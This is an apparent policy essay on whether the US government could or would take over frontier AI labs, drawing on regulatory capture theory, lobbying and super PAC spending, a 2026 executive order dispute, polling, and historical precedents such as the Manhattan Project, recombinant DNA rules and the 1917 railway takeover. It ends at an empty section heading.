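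The public has far more votes than the industry, but the industry tends to win anyway because a small group can organise more easily. Stigler took this explanation from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021). Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $1 billion each and save the public $10 billion. The rule is worth having, but it saves each American only about $30, which is too little to make anyone hire a lobbyist. Each company would willingly spend $50 million to avoid losing $1 billion.

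Olson's argument mostly holds even for a possible AI catastrophe, where everyone's life is at stake. One voter's letter to Congress barely changes the chance of a government takeover, however much that voter has to lose, so most people leave the letter-writing to others. A lab's lobbyist might change that chance quite a lot.

Money is the most obvious way to influence officials, whether through campaign spending or their own investments. David Sacks kept ties to his venture capital firm while he was the White House's AI czar, which required ethics waivers. According to Michigan Public (2025), he told his podcast audience that he had sold holdings worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that the job had cost him a lot of money.

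The prospect of a job can have a similar effect, since an official who hopes to work for a company later has a reason to go easy on it now. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) mentions a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and then left for a senior post at a company the agency regulated.

Officials may also adopt the industry's views without being offered a bribe or a job. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that the older it got, the more it would "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it proves only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected capture.

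Dependence on companies for information may matter most for AI, because the government has so few testers of its own. An official who cannot test a model has to ask its maker what it can do, and even an honest maker will choose what to test and how to describe the results. Companies can also threaten to sue, which *Harnessing Industry Influence* (Tai, 2019) includes as a form of pressure. Technology groups threatened to challenge President Biden's AI order, according to NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access*.

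### What would count as proof

All of these pressures are common, which makes capture easy to allege but hard to prove. Carpenter and Moss compare the usual evidence of capture to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father is murdered. The quarrel would be good reason to question the son, but it would not be enough to convict him.

Their own definition, which The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes in full, sets a higher standard. An accuser has to identify a public interest and show that policy "consistently or repeatedly" departs from it in the industry's favour, and that it does so "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

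This rules out two things that people often call capture. One is ordinary lobbying, in which a company argues its case and officials may reject it, or accept it because it is right. The other is honest agreement, as when an official has always believed that regulation would hand the AI race to China and Meta thinks so too.

The standard is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest is, and Engstrom (2013) points out that a capture claim also requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Daniel Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one can look for the public interest in the laws Congress has passed, and that capture ranges from weak to strong.

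Interest groups may also allege regulatory capture because a decision went against them. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (2022) examined 41 rules and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. Groups that took part in the same decision disagreed about whether the industry had captured it, even when they were given the same definition of capture. The study attributes this to groups being more likely to call a process captured when they don't get what they want from it.

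### Rules as a barrier, or no rules at all

Sacks accuses Amodei of wanting rules because they would burden Anthropic's smaller rivals. Even well-meant rules can burden small firms more than large ones. Conversable Economist (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's view that large firms could absorb the costs of drug trials and the 2010 bank reforms much more easily than small ones, and many smaller banks closed after the reforms.

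Other critics say that the companies want no rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, complained in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". He exaggerates, because Anthropic spends money to support stronger safeguards. The two accusations could be true of different companies, or of one company at different times.

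We would expect a lab to resist a takeover under either accusation, so its opposition doesn't help us decide which one fits. A lab that seeks a barrier against competitors wants to keep the profits that the barrier protects, and a takeover would put those profits at the state's disposal. A lab that objects to a month of government testing would object far more to losing the final say over its models.

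A lab might not oppose every takeover. It might want the government to seize its main competitor. If it were close to bankruptcy, it might welcome a government purchase of its own shares, especially if its lobbyists had helped set the price.

### The signing that Trump cancelled

The best-documented dispute over industry influence is about the executive order on AI and cybersecurity that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. He had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May.

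Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials in April. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then head of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them about it, according to O'Brien (2026) in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. The executive order that followed would have set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign it the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air, as Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call*.

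According to Fortune (2026), Sacks, by then an outside adviser, had attended briefings on the order that week and indicated that he would not oppose it. He began to object the night before the signing and called Trump in the morning. He feared that the voluntary review would become a licensing system, slow releases and cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote an official who said that Sacks had called "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it".

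Accounts differ on whether Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also intervened. Semafor reported that they had helped persuade the White House to back out. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that both men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk called the claim false and said Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg, according to TRT World.

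Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then worked with Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to revive the order. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies helped their case by telling the administration that it could not delay an order indefinitely. Officials met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump approved the new version that night because, WIRED writes, he felt there was "enough industry buy-in" for a 30-day window.

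BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable differences between the leaked May draft and the final order. The order cut the government's early access to a model from up to 90 days to up to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. It also gave the commerce secretary a formal place in the consultations. Frazier and Rozenshtein found that the draft already contained the clause ruling out mandatory licensing. According to Axios, Sacks and an official at the National Economic Council had pushed for such wording, so they may have shaped the order well before the telephone call.

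People who followed the dispute closely disagreed about who won. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* reports that Sacks called the shorter window "a game changer" because labs could now take part without delaying their releases. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won on timing but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

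### What the record shows about cause

Calling this capture would require showing that 30 days served the public worse than 90. Carpenter's suggestion of looking to statutes does not help much here, because Congress has passed no law on testing frontier models. The order itself aimed to find and fix software flaws before attackers could exploit them. More time with a model might help the government do that, but a 90-day window could also have kept a useful defensive tool from the trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, for two months longer.

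Frazier and Rozenshtein think the original order was worth its drawbacks, but accept that reasonable people can disagree. They cite Neil Chilson, an analyst at the free-market Abundance Institute, who counted six models released within three months. If the order had covered all six, testers would have had about six models to test at any time with a 90-day window, and two with a 30-day window. Sacks said that officials meant the order to cover only models with big jumps in hacking ability, like Mythos. If so, the queue would be much shorter and Chilson's objection weaker.

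Sacks's call very probably caused the 12-day delay. The White House had invited five companies to the ceremony, which suggests that Trump intended to sign the order, and he cancelled within hours of the call. WIRED's account, which rests on unnamed sources, also suggests that the companies' views affected the length of the window.

The industry was on both sides. Semafor reports that OpenAI supported the May version, and some of the largest companies later pressed for an order of some kind. Sacks is a venture capitalist, but he also has firm opinions about regulation and China, and he might have made the same decision without any investments. One of Axios's sources said Trump "just hates regulation". Trump also cited China in public, saying that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead.

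A technology industry source also raised practical objections that were reasonable regardless of who made them. The source asked Axios why the Treasury would take a leading role in fixing software flaws, and whether a 90-day window would stop companies from sharing models with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

A single order cannot show a consistent departure from the public interest either. A critic could add that Trump scrapped Biden's AI order on his first day back in office and signed an order in December 2025 to undo state AI laws, both of which pleased much of the industry. But he had campaigned on repealing Biden's order, so he may have done that without direction from the industry, even if the repeal was a mistake.

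The industry therefore probably influenced the June order, but capture is unproved. Influence alone could still seriously hinder a takeover. Trump wanted the companies' agreement before he asked for 30 days of voluntary access, and they are unlikely to agree to give up control of their models.

### What the companies spend

POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it this year. Older technology companies spend more. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter. In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, compared with $3.53 million for Anthropic and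 $2.22 million for OpenAI, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

These sums are tiny compared with what is at stake. The $7.5 million is less than 0.05% of the revenue Anthropic alone took in that quarter. If lobbying had even a small chance of preventing a takeover, the labs could justify spending far more on it.

They and their investors have put much more into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on an election as long as they do not coordinate with the candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election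 bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

Two networks supplied the money, and they wanted different things:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
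| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million in support |

In February Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related non-profit, Public First Action, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic has barred the non-profit from spending its money on elections.

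Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, ran for Congress in a Democratic primary. Leading the Future helped defeat him in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

The networks became more cautious after that. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races also lost, and that Democrats won control of Congress. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

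Election results may understate the effect of this spending. Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that used a large fund to punish candidates who opposed the industry. A legislator who saw $8 million spent on defeating Bores might quietly drop a bill on AI, and nobody would count that as a victory for the super PAC. Public First's opposing money should weaken this threat, at least for politicians who want moderate safety rules. A politician who proposed a takeover could expect little help from Anthropic, Public First's biggest donor, because it would be one of the companies taken over.

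### The lab the government punished

The main evidence against capture is how the administration treated Anthropic. It blacklisted the company early in 2026, and in June it forced Anthropic's two best models off the market, ten days after Trump signed the order. If the leading AI companies had captured their regulator, as Stigler's theory predicts, the administration should not have treated one of them this way.

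That refutes the idea that the industry as a whole controls the government. Few specialists now expect such control anyway. Moss and Carpenter conclude from recent research that capture is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional", and that the old view that powerful companies inevitably buy their regulators is too simple.

Rival companies may have been using the government against Anthropic. Other labs had accepted the Pentagon's terms and could hope to gain the work Anthropic lost. Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, could reach the president by phone. O'Brien reports that when Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that officials could "weaponize" its vague terms against companies they were fighting, and named Anthropic.

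This theory can explain too much, because any help a lab gets can be credited to its own lobbyists and any harm to its rivals' lobbyists. Testing it would require evidence that a competitor asked for the action. Judge Lin traced the blacklisting to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and its criticism of the government, which could explain it without a competitor's involvement. Amazon's reported tip-off about Fable 5 is weak evidence of such a request, because Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic and is unlikely to want its products banned.

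Officials also have aims of their own that no company had to suggest. The Pentagon wanted a model without Anthropic's restrictions, and the Commerce Department was apparently worried about hackers.

Competition between factions inside the government explains the rewriting of the June order better than industry influence does. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) relays a Politico report that senior staff had split into three camps over AI rules. Sacks spoke for the camp that wanted light regulation, while Bessent took the risks from frontier models more seriously. Outside the White House, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement had urged him to make testing mandatory. Companies could find allies and enemies among these groups, and Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the outcome depended on whom Trump had spoken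 to last.

A president who wanted to seize one unpopular lab might therefore meet less resistance than Stigler's theory suggests. Some competitors might keep quiet because they could pick up the lab's customers and staff. But they would also have to worry about being next, and a technology trade association did back Anthropic in court against the Pentagon. To stop the danger and not just delay it, the government would probably have to take over every lab at once, and donors to both Leading the Future and Public First would probably oppose that.

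## Whether acting serves the politicians who decide

A president could risk offending the donors behind both AI super PAC networks if a takeover won more votes than it lost. President Trump cannot run again in 2028, but he presumably cares whether someone from his party succeeds him. However, a takeover would be meant to prevent a disaster, and politicians rarely get credit for disasters that don't happen.

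### Votes for relief but not for levees

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied how American voters respond to federal spending on disaster relief, such as compensation for farmers' ruined crops, and on disaster preparedness, such as flood defences and hurricane planning. They matched both kinds of spending to the results of five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, in about 3,100 counties. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, the damage the county had suffered and how it had voted at the previous election.

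Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Nationally, each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes, although each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. As one would expect from these incentives, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

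Who got the money mattered to voters, who rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but not relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. They were not simply forgetting what happened early in a term, because spending in the year before an election had much the same effect as spending over three years. Preparedness projects did not win votes even when the same president started and finished them, so confusion over who deserved the credit probably wasn't the reason either.

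A takeover would do badly by that standard, since it would benefit everyone by preventing a catastrophe that nobody would then experience. But it would be much more noticeable than a levee, because the government would be seizing a company worth more than a trillion dollars. In that respect it is more like airport security, which Healy and Malhotra offer as an exception. Anyone who caught a flight after 11 September 2001 could see the results of the government's heavy spending on security, but that spending came after an attack had already happened.

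Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do value prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. The preference held even when respondents saw a list of ten arguments for relief. Ballot measures to fund prevention also pass about as often as other ballot measures. The study suggests that incumbents may get no reward for prevention because voters seldom hear about it, whereas relief comes while the disaster is major news.

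Both studies could be right. Voters might reward prevention if they knew about it and believed it had been necessary. A president could easily publicise the seizure of a lab, but would find it much harder to prove that the lab would otherwise have caused a catastrophe.

### A president's sums

A hypothetical president believes there is a 10% chance that a lab's next model will cause a disaster, and that seizing the lab would certainly prevent it. The second belief is optimistic, which strengthens the case for a takeover. The table gives invented scores for harm to the country and the blame the president would receive.

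| | Danger real (10%) | Danger not real (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if the president seizes the lab | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Harm if the president waits | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Blame if the president seizes the lab | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Blame if the president waits | 60 | 0 | 6 |

A seizure would do the country less harm on average than waiting (5 points against 10), but the president would be better off waiting, which brings 6 points of blame against 20 for a seizure. A seizure brings the same blame whether or not the danger is real, because either way the public sees lawsuits, a huge bill and no disaster. If the president waits and disaster strikes, the lab takes some of the blame.

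On these numbers, a seizure benefits the country once the chance of disaster passes 5%, but benefits the president only once it passes 33%. Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity, 10% to 25%, falls between those thresholds.

The gap widens if the danger is further in the future. If half of it would come after the president left office, the average blame for waiting would fall from 6 to 3, and a successor would carry the rest. Blame also stops growing long before harm does. A disaster 100 times worse would raise the average harm from waiting to 1,000, but voters can do no more than remove the president from office, and human extinction would leave no voters. The table leaves out a president's conscience and concern for family, which could also be reasons to act.

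Now suppose there is a highly visible accident, such as a model shutting down hospitals for a day. The public would understand why the government wanted the lab, so the blame for a seizure might fall to 5. If the president ignored the accident and a disaster followed, the public would be much less forgiving, and the blame might rise to 90. Even if the chance of disaster were still 10%, waiting would then bring 9 points of blame on average, compared with 5 for a seizure. The accident could therefore change the president's decision even if officials learned nothing new about the danger.

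Hurricane Katrina had a similar effect on California's flood defences. In January 2005 experts were already calling the levees in the state's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale work began only after the hurricane flooded New Orleans that August. The next year 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control.

Concern about flooding didn't last, even in New Orleans. Healy and Malhotra report that in late 2006, 30% of residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The second question allowed only one answer, so the real fall was probably smaller. Still, a president who wanted to seize a lab after an accident might not have long before public concern faded.

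Katrina also showed that a bungled response can hurt the party in power. The government spent more than $94.8 billion on relief, yet the Republicans lost heavily in 2006 and 2008, perhaps because voters remembered the chaotic first days better than the money. A president who seized a lab might fare no better if its staff then quit.

### China

When Trump called off the signing of his AI order on 21 May, he gave the race with China as a reason. Mitchell (2026), in *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*, quotes him as saying that the United States had "a very substantial lead on AI", which was bringing in "tremendous numbers of jobs". He thought the order "could have been a blocker". Since he saw even a voluntary review as a threat to America's lead, he would need an extraordinary reason to stop a lab altogether.

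Competition with China also gives a president a political reason to leave the labs alone. If he slowed them down and a Chinese company then took the lead, voters would know to blame him, whereas no single decision would stand out as the cause if he let the race continue and it made an accident more likely.

Fear of China could still lead to a takeover, as Aschenbrenner predicted, if a president thought the state would beat China sooner or guard the model weights better than the labs would. But the president would then be acting to speed up the labs' work, while the founders' warnings are a reason to slow it down.

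Voters seem to worry less about the race than Trump does. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

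Many voters still care who leads in AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, in which some 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten. A president who seized a lab would have to persuade these people that the country could safely lose some of its lead.

### Growth and share prices

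Trump's remark about jobs points to another worry, that the economy now depends on AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026), who was President Obama's chief economist, tried to measure how much. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to compare the present with a world in which the data centre boom never happened.

Spending on data centres and the equipment inside them has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of American GDP. The construction boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported and imports don't count towards GDP. Share prices have also risen with the boom, which makes people richer and more willing to spend. Including that effect, the boom has raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

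If the construction boom ended and the share gains vanished, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. The first-year loss would be roughly $170 billion of output, which is large but far short of a recession. Furman cautions that this is only one model.

The stock market is more exposed. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Taking over one lab might not end the boom, but investors in the others would wonder whether theirs was next. Some of the losses could also fall on unexpected parties. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) finds that technology companies increasingly pay for data centres through leases, joint ventures and private loans, which makes it harder to see who would owe what if a project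 failed.

A president who believed the founders would think it well worth losing half a percentage point of growth to avoid a catastrophe, but one who only half believed them would be risking a fall in voters' retirement savings, at a time he chose, to prevent something that might never have happened.

### Soldiers and party loyalists

Military commanders who rely on a model would like the right to overrule its maker, which a takeover could give them. But they also want the next model, and a takeover that halted research or drove out the engineers would deprive them of it. In 2026 the Pentagon had an easier option than a takeover, because other labs had accepted its terms when Anthropic refused. It would have a much stronger motive to seize a lab that had something no competitor could supply.

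Party ideology is a weaker obstacle than it used to be. Republicans have long preferred private ownership, but Trump has taken a government stake in Intel and special rights over U.S. Steel. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a June 2026 poll in which 52% of voters considered Big Tech the greater threat to the country and 47% chose big government. In 2019, more voters had chosen big government than Big Tech. Republicans were split in the 2026 poll, and very conservative voters still feared the government more.

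People can also dislike government ownership in general and accept a particular case of it. In August, Napolitan News Service (2025) asked whether it was appropriate for Washington to take "a significant ownership stake" in a private business, and 23% said yes while 56% said no. In the same survey, 43% favoured the Intel deal and 38% opposed it.

### Who wants the state to own the labs

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to share in the wealth that AI creates. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he also promises that the government would use its shares and board seats to block harmful decisions. His bill's legality is doubtful, but it is the most developed proposal for public ownership so far.

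Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders want to turn OpenAI and Anthropic into public laboratories if the markets reject them. National security journalist Spencer Ackerman wants to disarm the companies' owners by taking the technology from them. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, has drafted a bill that mentions nationalisation as one possible response to superintelligence.

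These people would want a takeover at different times. Bernie Sanders's fund is worth most while the companies thrive, whereas Schneier and Nathan Sanders would have the government step in after the companies fail. Blackburn's bill is meant for a technology that does not exist yet. Only Ackerman's reason applies equally whether the labs are rich, bankrupt or close to superintelligence.

They would also want different things from the labs afterwards. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) objects that public shareholding "entangles corporate profit and valuation with the public interest", and so gives the government a reason to remove regulation that hinders the companies. Sanders's own programme contains this conflict, because he also wants a mandatory pause, which could shrink the fund that is supposed to pay every American.

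A takeover for national security would probably put the Pentagon in the place of AI's current owners. People who want to take power away from those owners would presumably be unhappy with that, and for anyone worried about concentrated power it might be worse than leaving the labs alone.

Support for a takeover may also depend on who is president. Until January 2029, a takeover would put the labs under Trump, and 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI in the Associated Press poll. Democrats who favour public ownership in principle might well prefer to wait for a Democratic president, but many Republicans would then lose whatever enthusiasm they had. Sanders's bill tries to avoid this problem by giving the shares to a commission whose members the president could not choose freely. Such a commission is easier for the opposition to accept, but it could hardly act quickly in an emergency.

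Voters may be less partisan about government control of AI than politicians are. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,690 adults, taken while the government was restricting Anthropic's models. Asked who should have the final authority when the government and an AI company disagree about safety, 49% chose the government and 15% chose the company. The government was the choice of 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans, even though Trump was president.

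### Whether the public is worried enough

This last result suggests a good reply to the argument that prevention doesn't benefit politicians. If people already fear AI, a president might not have to wait for an accident before acting.

Public concern about AI was high in 2026. In the Associated Press poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) polled people in June and July, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Among Republicans, 58% said so, up from 53% in late winter. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, found that distrust of Big Tech also crossed party lines.

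Public ownership also polls well when the question presents it as a benefit to the public. Verasight asked about a proposal to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public", and 69% supported it. Support fell to 64% when the question named Bernie Sanders, and among Republicans it fell from 59% to 48%. The version naming Sanders, quoted in Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan*, doesn't mention that the government would get votes and board seats, or that existing shareholders would lose half the value of their holdings.

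Other survey questions show more doubt. In July CNBC found voters wary of government ownership in companies, according to Opinion Today (2026). When Sargent and colleagues asked whom people "would trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems, the most common answer was none of the options. Among those who chose one, more than half preferred either a partnership between government and business or one between several countries, and far fewer chose the US government alone.

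The word "nationalise" also affects public support. During the banking crisis in 2009, Gallup found that support for government control of big banks depended on whether people were asked about taking them over or nationalising them. Democrats are more comfortable with government control. People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) reports a September poll of Democratic voters in which far more supported than opposed "public ownership and operation" of AI, though the author commissioned the poll and favours public ownership.

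None of these polls asked whether the government should seize a lab because its founders say it is dangerous. Verasight's question about final authority comes closest, since a takeover means having the final say. But it covered only disputes over safety, not everything a lab builds, and 49% is just short of a majority. People also had little faith in either side. Asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and more than half chose neither. CBS News likewise found that most Americans doubt government policy will ensure that AI is used appropriately.

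It is also unclear how many people would change their vote over AI. The Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll (2026) found in July that 53% of voters would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured slowing AI down. Such questions probably exaggerate AI's effect on votes, because they ask about one issue in isolation. When the Marquette Law School Poll (2026) asked adults that month for their most important issue, inflation and the cost of living came first with 35%, followed by the economy with 15%. AI was not on the published list, possibly because the pollsters didn't offer it as an answer.

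Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) gave people a list of seven AI policies in July and let them pick as many as they liked. The most popular, chosen by 39.9%, was a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend. This fits the pattern in disaster relief, where voters rewarded payments to individuals but not spending on shared protection.

The public is probably concerned enough for some kind of action to be popular. But a politician who wanted credit for acting could support a law that lets the government block risky models, rather than a takeover. In Verasight's June poll, 81% of adults favoured such a law, including 80% of Republicans. It would cost far less than buying a lab, and politicians could still blame the company if something went wrong.

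## When governments took over, and when makers' warnings led to less

Governments have sometimes taken over private businesses even though prevention wins few votes. At least twice, scientists developing a technology have warned a government about it. One warning eventually led to a state monopoly, and the other to rules for research grants.

### Fission

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, split the uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to New York, saw that a chain reaction of such splits might make a bomb. Early in 1939 he asked other physicists to stop publishing on the subject so that Germany would not learn from their work. A group in Paris published anyway in April, and his attempt at secrecy failed.

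Szilard then drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed and dated 2 August 1939. They warned of "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" and asked the president to stay in touch with the physicists, secure uranium ore and help speed up the experiments. Roosevelt received the letter on 11 October and set up a committee, which provided $6,000 for materials.

Little else happened for two years. American officials committed themselves in the autumn of 1941, after a British committee of scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and could be ready in time to affect the war. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. The army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942 and spent about $2 billion on it. Although Einstein had signed the warning, it took three years for a full state project to begin, and the British report and the war probably did more to bring it about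 than the warning did.

There was no private fission industry in 1939, so the government had no shareholders to buy out. Szilard warned mainly that Germany might build the weapon first, which was a reason to go faster. The physicists asked for restraint only later. In June 1945 a group in Chicago urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on Japan, and in July Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition to President Truman. By then the state controlled the project completely. Officials rejected the group's advice, and the petition apparently did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

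Congress made state control permanent in the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act gave a civilian commission ownership of all the fissile material in the country and nearly all the plants that could make it. It required compensation for anyone who already owned such material. Many of the project's scientists had lobbied for civilian control, because an earlier bill would have given the armed forces more say. In 1954 Congress let private companies build and own reactors.

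The timing made this takeover cheap. A similar law for AI would have cost very little in 2015, when OpenAI was a new non-profit and Anthropic did not yet exist.

### Recombinant DNA

The AI founders are asking for something closer to what a group of biologists wanted in 1974. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and Berg put the experiment off after other scientists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people.

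In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, meaning DNA spliced together from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, to consider writing guidelines.

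As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the pause. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could go ahead, with precautions that matched the risk. On 23 June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that set four levels of physical containment, required weakened bacteria for riskier work and banned the most dangerous experiments.

The guidelines applied only to NIH-funded research, though other federal agencies soon adopted them. A university that broke them could lose its grants, but a private company could legally ignore them. Genentech, which would become the first big company built on the technique, had opened two months earlier.

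Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978, many of which would have extended the rules to companies. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission to regulate the research. Universities and many scientists lobbied against the bills. New evidence also suggested that the weakened laboratory bacteria could hardly survive in the human gut. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill in the autumn of 1977, and Congress passed none of the bills. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did make the NIH guidelines binding on everyone who worked there, including companies.

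The feared epidemic never came, and the NIH began to relax its rules within three years. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, later regretted signing it. If the government had taken over the laboratories in 1974, it would have been responding to a danger much smaller than the scientists thought. That gives officials some reason to wait before acting on the AI founders' warnings, although a model that has already broken into other companies' computers is better evidence of danger than Berg had.

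Grant rules worked because biologists needed the NIH's money. Frontier labs get theirs from investors and customers, so no federal agency can use funding to restrain them in the same way. Observing the pause also put much less at risk for a biologist, who might lose credit for a discovery, than pausing would for a lab, which could lose its place in a market worth trillions of dollars.

### The railways

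Most takeovers have had nothing to do with makers' warnings. By December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War, its railways were jammed. Loaded freight cars waited at the Atlantic ports for ships that had not arrived, and cities ran short of coal. The railway companies had set up a board to coordinate traffic, but the law discouraged competitors from pooling their trains and revenue. Frontier AI labs that want to slow down together face a similar problem under antitrust law.

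President Wilson took control of the railways on 28 December. Congress had added a clause to an army spending law 16 months earlier, letting the president take over transport systems in wartime. Congress still passes a large defence bill almost every year, and a similar clause might one day give a president power over AI labs.

The shareholders still owned the railways, and Congress agreed in March 1918 to pay them rent. Each company got its average annual operating income for the three years to June 1917, roughly $900 million a year for the whole industry. William McAdoo, the treasury secretary, ran the lines as a single network and relied heavily on experienced railway managers. The unions wanted the state to buy the railways after the war, but Congress returned them to their owners on 1 March 1920. Federal control had cost the Treasury about $1.1 billion.

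Of the takeovers here, this one most resembles the seizure of an AI industry, because most of the companies were large and solvent. The government rented them, which avoided the expense of buying them. But the same rent formula would not satisfy a fast-growing lab. Suppose a lab lost $5 billion in one year and $2 billion in the next, then earned $4 billion. Its average over the three years would be a loss of $1 billion, so the government would owe it no rent. Investors who had valued the lab at a trillion dollars would sue.

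### Airport screening

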